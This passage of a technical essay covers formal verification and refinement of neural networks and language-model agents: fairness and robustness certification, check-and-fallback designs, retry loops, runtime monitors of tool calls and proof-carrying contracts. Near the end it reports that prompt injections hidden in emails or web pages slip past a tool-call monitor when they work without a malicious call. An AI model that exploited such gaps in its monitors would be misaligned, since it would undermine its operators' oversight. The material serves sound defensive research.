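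The tests covered 32 networks that predict outcomes such as credit risk or reoffending, with age, gender or race as the protected attribute. All 32 gave different predictions for at least one pair of people who differed only in that attribute. The share of the input space that the tool certified as fair ranged from 19% to 99.8%. For the largest network, with 10,000 neurons, the tool took 101 seconds to certify 97.6% and prove unequal treatment in the other 2.4%. These percentages weight every combination of inputs equally, so they don't measure the share of real applicants whom a network treats fairly.

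A high score can also mean that a network hardly distinguishes between people. Of the five credit-risk networks, the two with certified shares above 99% were the least accurate.

The computation required grows quickly when the comparison involves more than two runs. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked how many clearly different scores one person could get if only their protected attributes changed. Ruling out more than k different scores takes k + 1 copies of the network, so they used a solver to find unfair pairs and then searched at random from those pairs. For one network that predicts income, they found people who could get 19 different scores.

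### Global robustness

Consistency requires similar inputs to give similar outputs everywhere, which researchers call global robustness. For a numerical output such as a refund, the requirement is

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all inputs x and x′

Bounding each copy separately is of little use here. If the bounds show only that both refunds lie between €5 and €200, the refunds could still differ by €195. Newer tools also calculate bounds on the difference between each neuron and the corresponding neuron in the other copy. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two copies of a tiny network that receive identical inputs. Subtracting the separate bounds allows the outputs to differ by up to 1, while tracking the difference through the layers proves that they are equal.

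A classifier cannot give the same label to all nearby inputs, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close together. Athavale and colleagues therefore apply this requirement only when the network is confident. In the strict version, two nearby inputs must get the same label if the network is confident about at least one of them. The weaker version requires this only if the network is confident about both, which suits a system that sends uncertain cases to a person.

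Their tool, TwoSafe, had two hours for each problem. Some of its results were:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Change ε | Confidence above | Strict version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier (CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | Timed out | Proved in 58 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | Proved in 112 minutes | Proved in 106 minutes |
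| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | Proved in 3 minutes | Proved in 2 minutes |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | Proved in 1 second | Proved in 11 seconds |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 seconds |

The previous tool had handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. But the aircraft proofs cover only part of the input space. In the activity network, a change of 0.001 is just 0.05% of an input's range. That network was also easier to verify than its size suggests, probably because its designers trained it with a penalty on large weights.

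*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds by splitting the problem according to whether the difference between twin neurons is positive or negative. On 817 problems, this solved more than splitting on individual neurons did, though the method isn't complete.

### Keeping a network fair during training

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, build equal treatment into training instead of checking for it afterwards. They start with a provably fair network, which is easy to find if it doesn't have to be accurate. For instance, a network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer. They then train the starting network with updates that provably preserve fairness.

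Fairness is therefore an invariant of the training loop, and each update is more like a step in a derivation than an ordinary training update is. The proof covers only fairness, so if the shop trained its network this way, it would still have to prove S2 separately.

### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Morgan resolves the paradox by changing the definition of refinement. The developer marks each variable as visible or hidden, and the calculus adds to the state a set H, called the shadow, which contains every value the hidden variable could still have given what an observer has seen. For every outcome of the new program, the old one must have an outcome with the same visible and hidden values and a shadow that is the same or smaller. Refinement can therefore reduce what an observer knows about the hidden variable but cannot increase it.

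In the two-bit example, H starts as {0, 1}. Setting the public bit freely leaves H unchanged, while out := secret leaves only the secret's actual value in it. The new order therefore does not allow refining the free choice to out := secret, but it still allows out := 0.

If the shop marks the surname as hidden, the refinement order also rejects the surname network, because S2 leaves every surname possible, while a refund of v − 5 from the network narrows H to names from N to Z. The developer doesn't have to add a comparison to S2, but still has to prove that the network meets the stricter definition. For a deterministic network, this means proving that the refund doesn't depend on the surname, with the same two-copy check as before.

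The observer in this theory has to remember earlier values. Consider the program

out := secret; out := 0

followed by a free choice of out. The ordinary laws let a developer drop out := 0, because the free choice overwrites it. They also let the developer refine the free choice into leaving out unchanged. What remains is out := secret. If these laws are to stay valid, the original program must already count as revealing the secret. In practice, this means that an assistant can't make a leak safe by overwriting it later.

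Larger systems need further conditions. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* reports that ignorance-preserving steps no longer combine safely in sequence when the developer can also change the data representation. It addresses this with preconditions and postconditions that relate two runs. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) notes that methods for sequential programs can miss leaks in the intermediate steps of concurrent programs.

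### Comparing random policies

"Equal orders get equal refunds" is too strict for a policy that samples its output. Suppose a policy refunds v with probability 0.7 and v − 5 with probability 0.3, regardless of the customer's surname. The policy treats two customers with the same order alike, yet they get the same refund with a probability of only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The developer therefore has to compare distributions, and require that customers with the same v and d have the same probability of each refund.

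Suppose the probability of a full refund is 0.9 for surnames from A to M and 0.5 for the rest. Every customer can still get either amount, so this policy refines S2. Morgan's shadow doesn't detect the difference either, because it records only which surnames are possible. But on a €50 item, customers in the first group get €49.50 on average and the rest get €47.50. In *A Kantorovich-Monadic Powerdomain for Information Hiding, with Probability and Nondeterminism*, McIver, Meinicke and Morgan extend the theory to probabilities, so a developer can compare how much information two programs reveal.

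No single pair of runs can prove that a random policy is unfair, and small differences take many runs to detect. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.68, a test at the 5% significance level would need about 8,400 runs per group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

Sometimes the developer can return to comparing single runs by treating the random number behind each draw as an input. If two copies always give the same refund for the same order and random number, their distributions must be equal. But two copies can fail this check even when their distributions are equal. For example, a policy could give full refunds to one group when the number is below 0.7 and to the other when it is above 0.3. Both groups would have the same chance of a full refund, but some numbers would give a full refund to only one of them.

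Whether refinement preserves equal treatment depends on how precisely the specification fixes the probabilities. If it gives an exact distribution that ignores the surname, every refinement has that same distribution, because the program can't be refined further. If it allows the probability of a full refund to be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.71, a refinement may use 0.69 for some customers and 0.71 for others. The range limits the inequality to two percentage points but doesn't prevent it.

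Language models add another difficulty, because two replies can differ in wording and still treat customers equally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares prompts that differ only in demographic information, and requires similar behaviour on the task rather than identical text. According to the paper, standard reward models and reinforcement learning methods don't enforce this. For the shop, the relevant behaviour would include the refund amount and whether the assistant passes the request to staff.

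## Checking each output instead of the network

The shop can guarantee acceptable refunds without proving anything about its network by checking each refund before paying it and having ordinary code replace the unacceptable ones. Constrained decoding gives a similar guarantee for rules that software can apply to unfinished text. Checking the finished output also works for networks that don't generate text and for models the shop can reach only through a provider's online service.

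### The check-and-fallback law

Let F be any program that refines w:[pre, post]. Then

w:[pre, post] ⊑ N; if post → skip ▯ ¬post → F fi

for any N that always terminates and changes only w, provided that pre does not mention w and post does not refer to w's earlier value. The instruction skip changes nothing, so the program keeps N's result if it satisfies post and otherwise runs the fallback F.

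The proof needs only the laws of the original calculus:

1. The sequence law, with pre as the intermediate condition, gives w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, pre]; w:[pre, post].
2. N refines the first half. Since pre doesn't mention w, and N changes nothing else, pre is still true when N finishes.
3. The case law splits the second half into "if post → w:[pre ∧ post, post] ▯ ¬post → w:[pre ∧ ¬post, post] fi". Its obligation, pre ⇒ post ∨ ¬post, is always true.
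4. In the first branch post already holds, so skip refines it. In the second, dropping ¬post weakens the precondition and leaves w:[pre, post], which F refines.

Monotonicity and transitivity combine these steps into the law.

The proof doesn't depend on N's weights. Step 2 requires only that N terminates and stays within its frame, and ordinary software can enforce both by setting a time limit and letting N write only to w. The proof also holds if N is random. An unannounced update, which could otherwise leave the shop with no guarantee, doesn't affect this one, because any model the provider substitutes runs under the same time limit and frame.

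For refunds, the program is

N; if v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v → skip ▯ r < v − 5 ∨ r > v → r := v fi

If N returns €47 for a €50 item, the customer gets €47. If it returns €60 or €0, or runs out of time and leaves a meaningless value in r, the customer gets €50. Without the check, a policy that gives an acceptable refund with probability 0.98 refines only S2 0.98⊕ abort. Adding the check makes it refine S2, and the fallback decides the other 2% of refunds.

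Since r := v satisfies S2 by itself, the shop needs another reason to run N. Perhaps N can estimate from a customer's description how worn an item is and deduct accordingly. If its acceptable refunds on a €50 item average €47.50, the checked program pays 0.98 × €47.50 + 0.02 × €50 = €47.55 on average, compared with €50 for r := v. The check and the fallback alone guarantee that the refund satisfies S2, and N is used to choose among the refunds that S2 allows.

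Both conditions on w are necessary. Suppose r initially holds the refund that a customer has asked for, and the specification is r:[0 ≤ r ≤ v, 0 ≤ r ≤ v]. Then skip is a valid fallback, but if N changes r from 40 to 60 on a €50 item, the check fails and skip leaves r at 60. A similar problem occurs when the postcondition refers to an earlier value, as in x:[true, x = x₀ + 1] with the fallback x := x + 1. If x starts at 7 and N sets it to 20, the fallback produces 21 instead of 8. A developer can avoid both problems by having N write to a separate variable and copying the value across only after it passes the check.

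### What the check needs

Software has to be able to decide at run time whether an output meets the postcondition. Checking S2 takes two comparisons. For equal treatment, the shop could keep a record of past refunds, check each new one against the earlier refund for the same price and number of days, and use that earlier amount as the fallback. A check for helpfulness would have to rely on a judge, and would guarantee only that the judge approved the output.

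The check should also get v from the shop's own records rather than depend on the model's reading of an email, as constrained decoding does.

A checker may be stricter than the postcondition. Step 4 still works with a test c in place of post, as long as pre ∧ c ⇒ post. A checker that sometimes rejects a good output therefore makes the shop use the fallback unnecessarily, but one that accepts a bad output breaks the guarantee.

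The software must check each output before it has any effect. If N can transfer money itself, checking r afterwards is too late. A chatbot that displays each word as it generates it has the same problem, because the customer reads the first half of a reply before the software can check the whole. The shop would have to hold back each reply until the software had checked all of it.

Finally, the fallback must already meet the specification. A fallback for refunds takes one line of code, but developers often use a network because nobody can write an ordinary program for the task. The usual alternative is to pass the case to a person, which meets the specification only if the contract allows it, as the version of the refund contract with the variable h does.

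### Assertions and coercions

The refinement calculus has two other constructs that look like checks. An assertion does nothing if its condition G is true and guarantees nothing if G is false. A coercion also does nothing if G is true, but if G is false it behaves like a miracle. Their weakest preconditions are

wp(assert G, R) = G ∧ R

wp(coerce G, R) = G ⇒ R

Placing each after N gives quite different results:

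| Program | If N's refund is bad | Refines S2? | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N; assert post | Guarantees nothing | Only if N already does | Yes |
| N; coerce post | The bad case is impossible | Yes | No |
| N; check with fallback | F replaces the refund | Yes | Yes |

An assertion adds nothing to the guarantee, because wp(N; assert post, post) equals wp(N, post). In most programming languages, a failed assertion stops the program with an error. That is much better than overpaying, but it doesn't satisfy S2, which requires that the customer receive a refund.

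A coercion makes the proof trivial, since wp(N, post ⇒ post) is true whenever N terminates. But no code can implement a coercion, so a developer who writes "N always returns a valid refund" into a design has assumed what needed to be proved.

### Retrying instead of falling back

A developer without a fallback might run N again until an output passes. If every attempt fails independently with probability 0.02, the probability that three attempts all fail is 0.02³, or eight in a million. If 0.02 is instead the average of a failure rate q(x) that varies with the input x, the share of requests that fail n attempts in a row is the average of q(x)ⁿ, which can be far higher than 0.02ⁿ.

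| How a 2% failure rate is spread | All 3 attempts fail | All 10 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 2% of the time | 8 in a million | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 1% of inputs always fail, the rest fail 1.01% of the time | 1.0001% | 1% |
| 2% of inputs always fail, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Real failures often look more like the lower rows. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues gave four language models 57 specifications for short pieces of Java code, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Each model tried each task ten times from scratch, and the program verifier KeY checked the results.

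| Model | Runs that KeY verified | Tasks with the same outcome in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 69% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 67% |

Claude passed all ten runs on 37 tasks and failed all ten on eight. If each run had failed independently with probability 0.21, the chance of a given task failing all ten would have been about one in six million. Kodetzki and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting alone may not be enough, and that the prompt, the specification or the model may have to change.

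An unlimited retry loop never returns a bad output, because it stops only when the postcondition holds, but it may never stop. If a deterministic network's first refund is bad, every retry produces the same refund. A language model with sampling gives every string a positive probability, so the loop ends with probability one if any acceptable answer exists. However, if acceptable answers have total probability p, the loop takes 1/p attempts on average, which is a billion attempts when p is one in a billion.

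The check-and-fallback law covers retrying without a new proof, as long as the number of attempts is limited. "Run N up to three times and stop at the first acceptable result" is a program that terminates and changes only w, so it can replace N in the law. Retries affect how often the fallback runs, but not the guarantee. If there is no fallback, and N succeeds with probability at least 0.98 on every input, three independent attempts refine S2 0.999992⊕ abort.

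Retrying also avoids the distortion that constrained decoding can cause. In the example with five binary digits, drawing whole strings until one is valid gives each valid string its proper probability of 1/17 and takes 1.9 attempts on average.

### A contract layer around language models

Many systems give the model an error message before each retry. The attempts are then no longer independent, and an input that always failed may succeed once the error message is included. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a software layer that adds such messages to retries for every call to a language model. DbC stands for Design by Contract, a method in which programmers write each software component's preconditions and postconditions in the code.

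The developer first defines data types for the input and the output, such as a record with a price and a date. The layer checks the input's type and precondition, calls the model, and then checks the output's type and postcondition. When a check fails, the layer adds a description of the problem to the next prompt. The prompt keeps the whole history of errors to keep the model from repeating an earlier mistake. The developer also sets a maximum number of attempts.

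If every attempt fails, the layer still returns something. It can return a raw output that hasn't passed the check. The shop then pays whatever N outputs in exactly the cases where its outputs are bad, so the program refines only S2 p⊕ abort, where p is the lowest probability, across all inputs, that at least one attempt passes. The layer can instead return a default value, but the developer has to choose one that meets the postcondition as well as having the right type. A default refund of €0, for example, has the right type but violates S2.

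The layer can also use the model to repair an input that fails its precondition. S2 does not permit this, because its frame contains only r. If the price is missing and the model fills in €60 for a €50 item, a refund of €58 will pass the check.

Leoveanu-Condrei measures the success probability as the share of runs that pass every check. To simplify reporting, the method groups the checks into families and multiplies their pass rates as if the families were independent. This can overstate the joint rate, as the three-curtain example showed. Leoveanu-Condrei also postulates that agents satisfying the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. This is true only in a limited sense, because the programs r := v and r := v − 5 both refine S2, but neither refines the other, and customers would notice the difference.

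### Supervising an agent's actions

An agent that uses tools has many effects during a session, so the software has to check each action before it happens. ContrAgent, the formula-based checker that Xiao and colleagues used to regrade recorded runs, can also do this while an agent is working.

The software's rules use temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It turns each rule into an automaton that reads the agent's actions one at a time. In one example, an agent needs approval before it issues a refund, and the refund can't exceed $42. If the agent has approval and proposes $50, no later action could make the session comply, so the software rejects the call before it runs. Depending on the contract, it then blocks the action, redirects the agent to a safe alternative or passes the case to a person. The agent also receives an explanation, such as an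 instruction to check the policy first.

Because the automaton keeps a record of earlier actions, it can detect violations that can't be seen by looking at any single call. For example, if the rule allows only two transfers, a third violates it even though the call may look exactly like the first two.

Blocking can't enforce every temporal rule. The agent can't break the rule "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" while the session continues, because it might still send the confirmation. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such obligations at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't meet them. The developer can instead require the confirmation as the very next action, which blocking can enforce, though the agent could still end the session without acting.

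In the terms of the calculus, blocking enforces a limit like W on every run, but whether the customer gets a refund still depends on the agent. The tests on customer-service procedures measured both. With no procedure to follow and no checks, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 32% of forbidden tasks correctly. Including the procedure in the prompt raised this to 94%, but the agent then completed only 64% of permitted tasks, compared with 90% under ContrAgent. The prompt worked worst for procedures with ten or more constraints, where the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, compared with all of them under ContrAgent.

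Switching to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, directly tested whether the guarantee depends on N. The prompted agent's score on forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%. Under ContrAgent the score stayed at 98%, so the check preserved the limit, but the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed fell from 90% to 68%.

The checks were also fast, adding a median of 0.14 seconds to tasks that took about two seconds. A second language model acting as judge added 1.34 seconds.

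### Requiring a proof for each action

ContrAgent's rules have to be simple enough for an automaton to decide immediately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply a machine-checkable proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent may have to search for a long time to find a proof, but the Airlock can check it quickly.

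The obligation is a weakest precondition. If B is the condition that the contract protects and c is the proposed call, the core of what the agent must prove is

B ⇒ wp(c, B)

for every state consistent with what the agent can see. B must also hold while the call is running, whatever the outside world returns. In a travel contract with a budget of €2,000, booking a hotel for €900 adds that amount to the total committed, so the agent has to show that the total is at most €1,100 beforehand. An email that tells the agent to send a passport to a stranger's address has no effect, because no valid proof exists for that call.

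Some clauses, such as a minimum rating for each hotel, need judgement. The parties agree in advance on a particular model and prompt, and the Airlock records the model's first answer so that the agent can't keep querying the model until it gets a better one. If the deadline passes before the agent proves that it has finished, the Airlock refunds the money it was holding, a fallback that the contract allows from the start.

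Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does.

### When the network writes a program

A language model can also write a program that calculates refunds, instead of calculating each refund itself. The verifier then checks only the program, and one proof covers every customer. Sampling, rounding and updates may all affect which program the model writes, but once the shop has installed r := v, the program is fixed and none of them affects a refund.

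This is a choice made at design time, like the training seed, but here the developer can realistically verify the result because the program is a few lines of code rather than billions of weights. If no attempt passes, the shop has no new program, but no customer has received a bad refund.

Tests alone may miss errors in such programs. In *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe how GPT-4 and the programming assistant Copilot wrote code that searches for the square root of N between 0 and N. This fails when N is between 0 and 1, because the root is then larger than N. The root of 0.25, for example, is 0.5. GPT-4's repaired version used a different method, but it could run forever on N = 5 because, with rounding, the estimate stops changing before the loop's exit condition becomes true.

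Their system, LLM4PR, has the model derive the program with Morgan's laws instead. The model chooses a law and fills in the missing part:

- For an assignment, the model supplies the expression E, and the software asks automatic provers to show that pre ⇒ post[E/x].
- For a sequence, it supplies the intermediate condition, and the software creates two smaller specifications.
- For a loop over rounded numbers, the software adds an assertion that the variant has changed on each pass. In exact arithmetic the assertion is always true. With rounding it can fail, and the program then stops with an error instead of running forever.

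If a proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again. After several failures, the software returns to the previous specification and prompts the model for a different law. A wrong choice can therefore waste time but can't put unproved code into the program.

The same group developed this into Refine4LLM and presented it at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. In *Automated Program Refinement*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025) added a way to extend the calculus by learning new laws. On program refinement and code generation benchmarks, the system produced more robust code than earlier methods and reduced refinement and verification time. According to the tool's page, *Refine4LLM*, the experiments used GPT-4 Turbo with four automatic provers connected to the proof assistant Coq.

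Kodetzki and colleagues give the model a smaller role. A person chooses the laws, and the model writes only the assignments and method calls at the end of each branch of the derivation. The success rates of 67–79% are for these small pieces. An older search-based method, which produces only correct code, solved 10.5% of the tasks because it couldn't handle method calls or changes to arrays.

### Deriving hardware

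Hardware errors are expensive because a finished chip is hard to change. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) applies refinement to register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a circuit's stored values change on each clock tick. The paper cites a finding that 44.2% of model-written designs that passed all the tests in a standard benchmark failed formal verification.

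A circuit runs indefinitely, so the specification statement has a precondition, a postcondition and a condition, dur, that must hold throughout. It can also include assumptions about the circuit's surroundings. A language model first translates an ordinary-language description into such a contract in Dafny. The model then makes specific design choices, such as which invariant to use, and the software selects the matching law from a set of 26. Dafny checks the law's proof obligations before the software applies it.

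The worked example finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, a and b. The contract requires their greatest common divisor to stay the same throughout. Its postcondition is false, which no program that had to finish could satisfy, but this circuit never reaches a final state.

The model proposes the contract's conditions as the invariant, which reduces the task to designing a single clock cycle. It then proposes three cases, a > b, a < b and a = b, and Dafny confirms that they cover every possibility. To ensure progress, the model proposes that a + b must fall whenever the two numbers differ. It suggests replacing a with a − b in the first case, replacing b with b − a in the second, and changing nothing in the third. Starting from 12 and 18, the circuit goes to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6.

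Suppose that, before splitting the cases, the model had required a + b to decrease. That specification is infeasible, because when a = b no change can lower the sum while keeping the greatest common divisor the same. Dafny finds the conflict when the derivation stalls, and the software backtracks.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 236 problems from three benchmarks. They audited the problems and found defects in 26, including nine where the tests contradicted the written description. The table gives the number of problems passed with Gemini 3.8 Flash, then with Gemini 4 Argon.

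| Method | Could see the tests? | Passed, of 210 sound problems | Passed, of 9 contradictory problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | No | 198, 200 | 0, 1 |
| MAGE, a system of several agents | No | 203, 202 | 0, 1 |
| Refinement | No | 202, 201 | 0, 0 |
| MAGE | Yes | 209, 210 | 6, 8 |
| Refinement, with descriptions amended to match the tests | Indirectly | 205, 204 | 6, 6 |

On the sound problems, refinement did about as well as the other methods that couldn't see the tests, and it produced a proof that each finished design satisfied its contract. It used more computation than a single call (4.8 million tokens compared with 0.8 million, with Flash) but less than MAGE. Dafny accounted for only 4% of the running time with Flash and 13% with Argon.

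The system can also combine steps that often occur together into a single law. On the 224 problems it solved both with and without these combined laws, it took 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much time in Dafny without them.

### Incomplete specifications

A check enforces the specification as written, so the surname network would pass the S2 check every time. In the hardware tests, a design could pass most of the contradictory problems only by violating the original description. After Li and colleagues changed the descriptions to match the tests, their system produced proofs for the new behaviour just as it had for the old.

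A language model that translates a request into formulas can introduce such gaps. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to find a day when three people can meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first formulas state when each person is free but not when they are busy. A solver could therefore correctly report that Monday satisfies these formulas, although only David is free that day.

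Sampling several designs for the same description can help find gaps of this kind. Li and colleagues had their system produce five designs for each defective problem. On the ambiguous problems, at least two of the five satisfied the description but behaved differently from each other, which showed an engineer that the description left something open.

### Requirements outside the check

Other failures involve no malicious tool call, so a checker that sees only tool calls can't prevent them. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in an email or web page to take over an agent. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% without prior knowledge of the attacks. Across all 22 models tested, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it write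 something harmful in its reply.

### The cost of refused outputs

Every refused output, even one refused correctly, creates extra work or leaves a task unfinished. If the shop handles a million refunds a day, passes every failure to staff and has a 98% pass rate, staff receive 20,000 cases a day. In the healthcare part of the tests on customer-service procedures, ContrAgent reduced the share of permitted tasks that agents completed from 90% to 83%, because the agents didn't try again after a refusal, though they could have.

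Checkers sometimes reject correct outputs. In the Java study, 87 of the 643 failed runs had produced correct code that KeY couldn't verify because of a limitation with recursive methods. Leoveanu-Condrei warns that contracts can be so strict that they make systems brittle, or too permissive to guarantee much.

Customers may also learn to trigger the fallback. If confusing emails make the network fail and the fallback is r := v, customers can reliably get a full refund by writing a confusing email. Every payment still satisfies S2, but the shop loses the deductions it installed the network to make. The shop could instead use r := v − 5 as the fallback, which also satisfies S2. Customers would then have no reason to confuse the network, but those whose honest emails it misreads would always get the smallest refund the rule allows.
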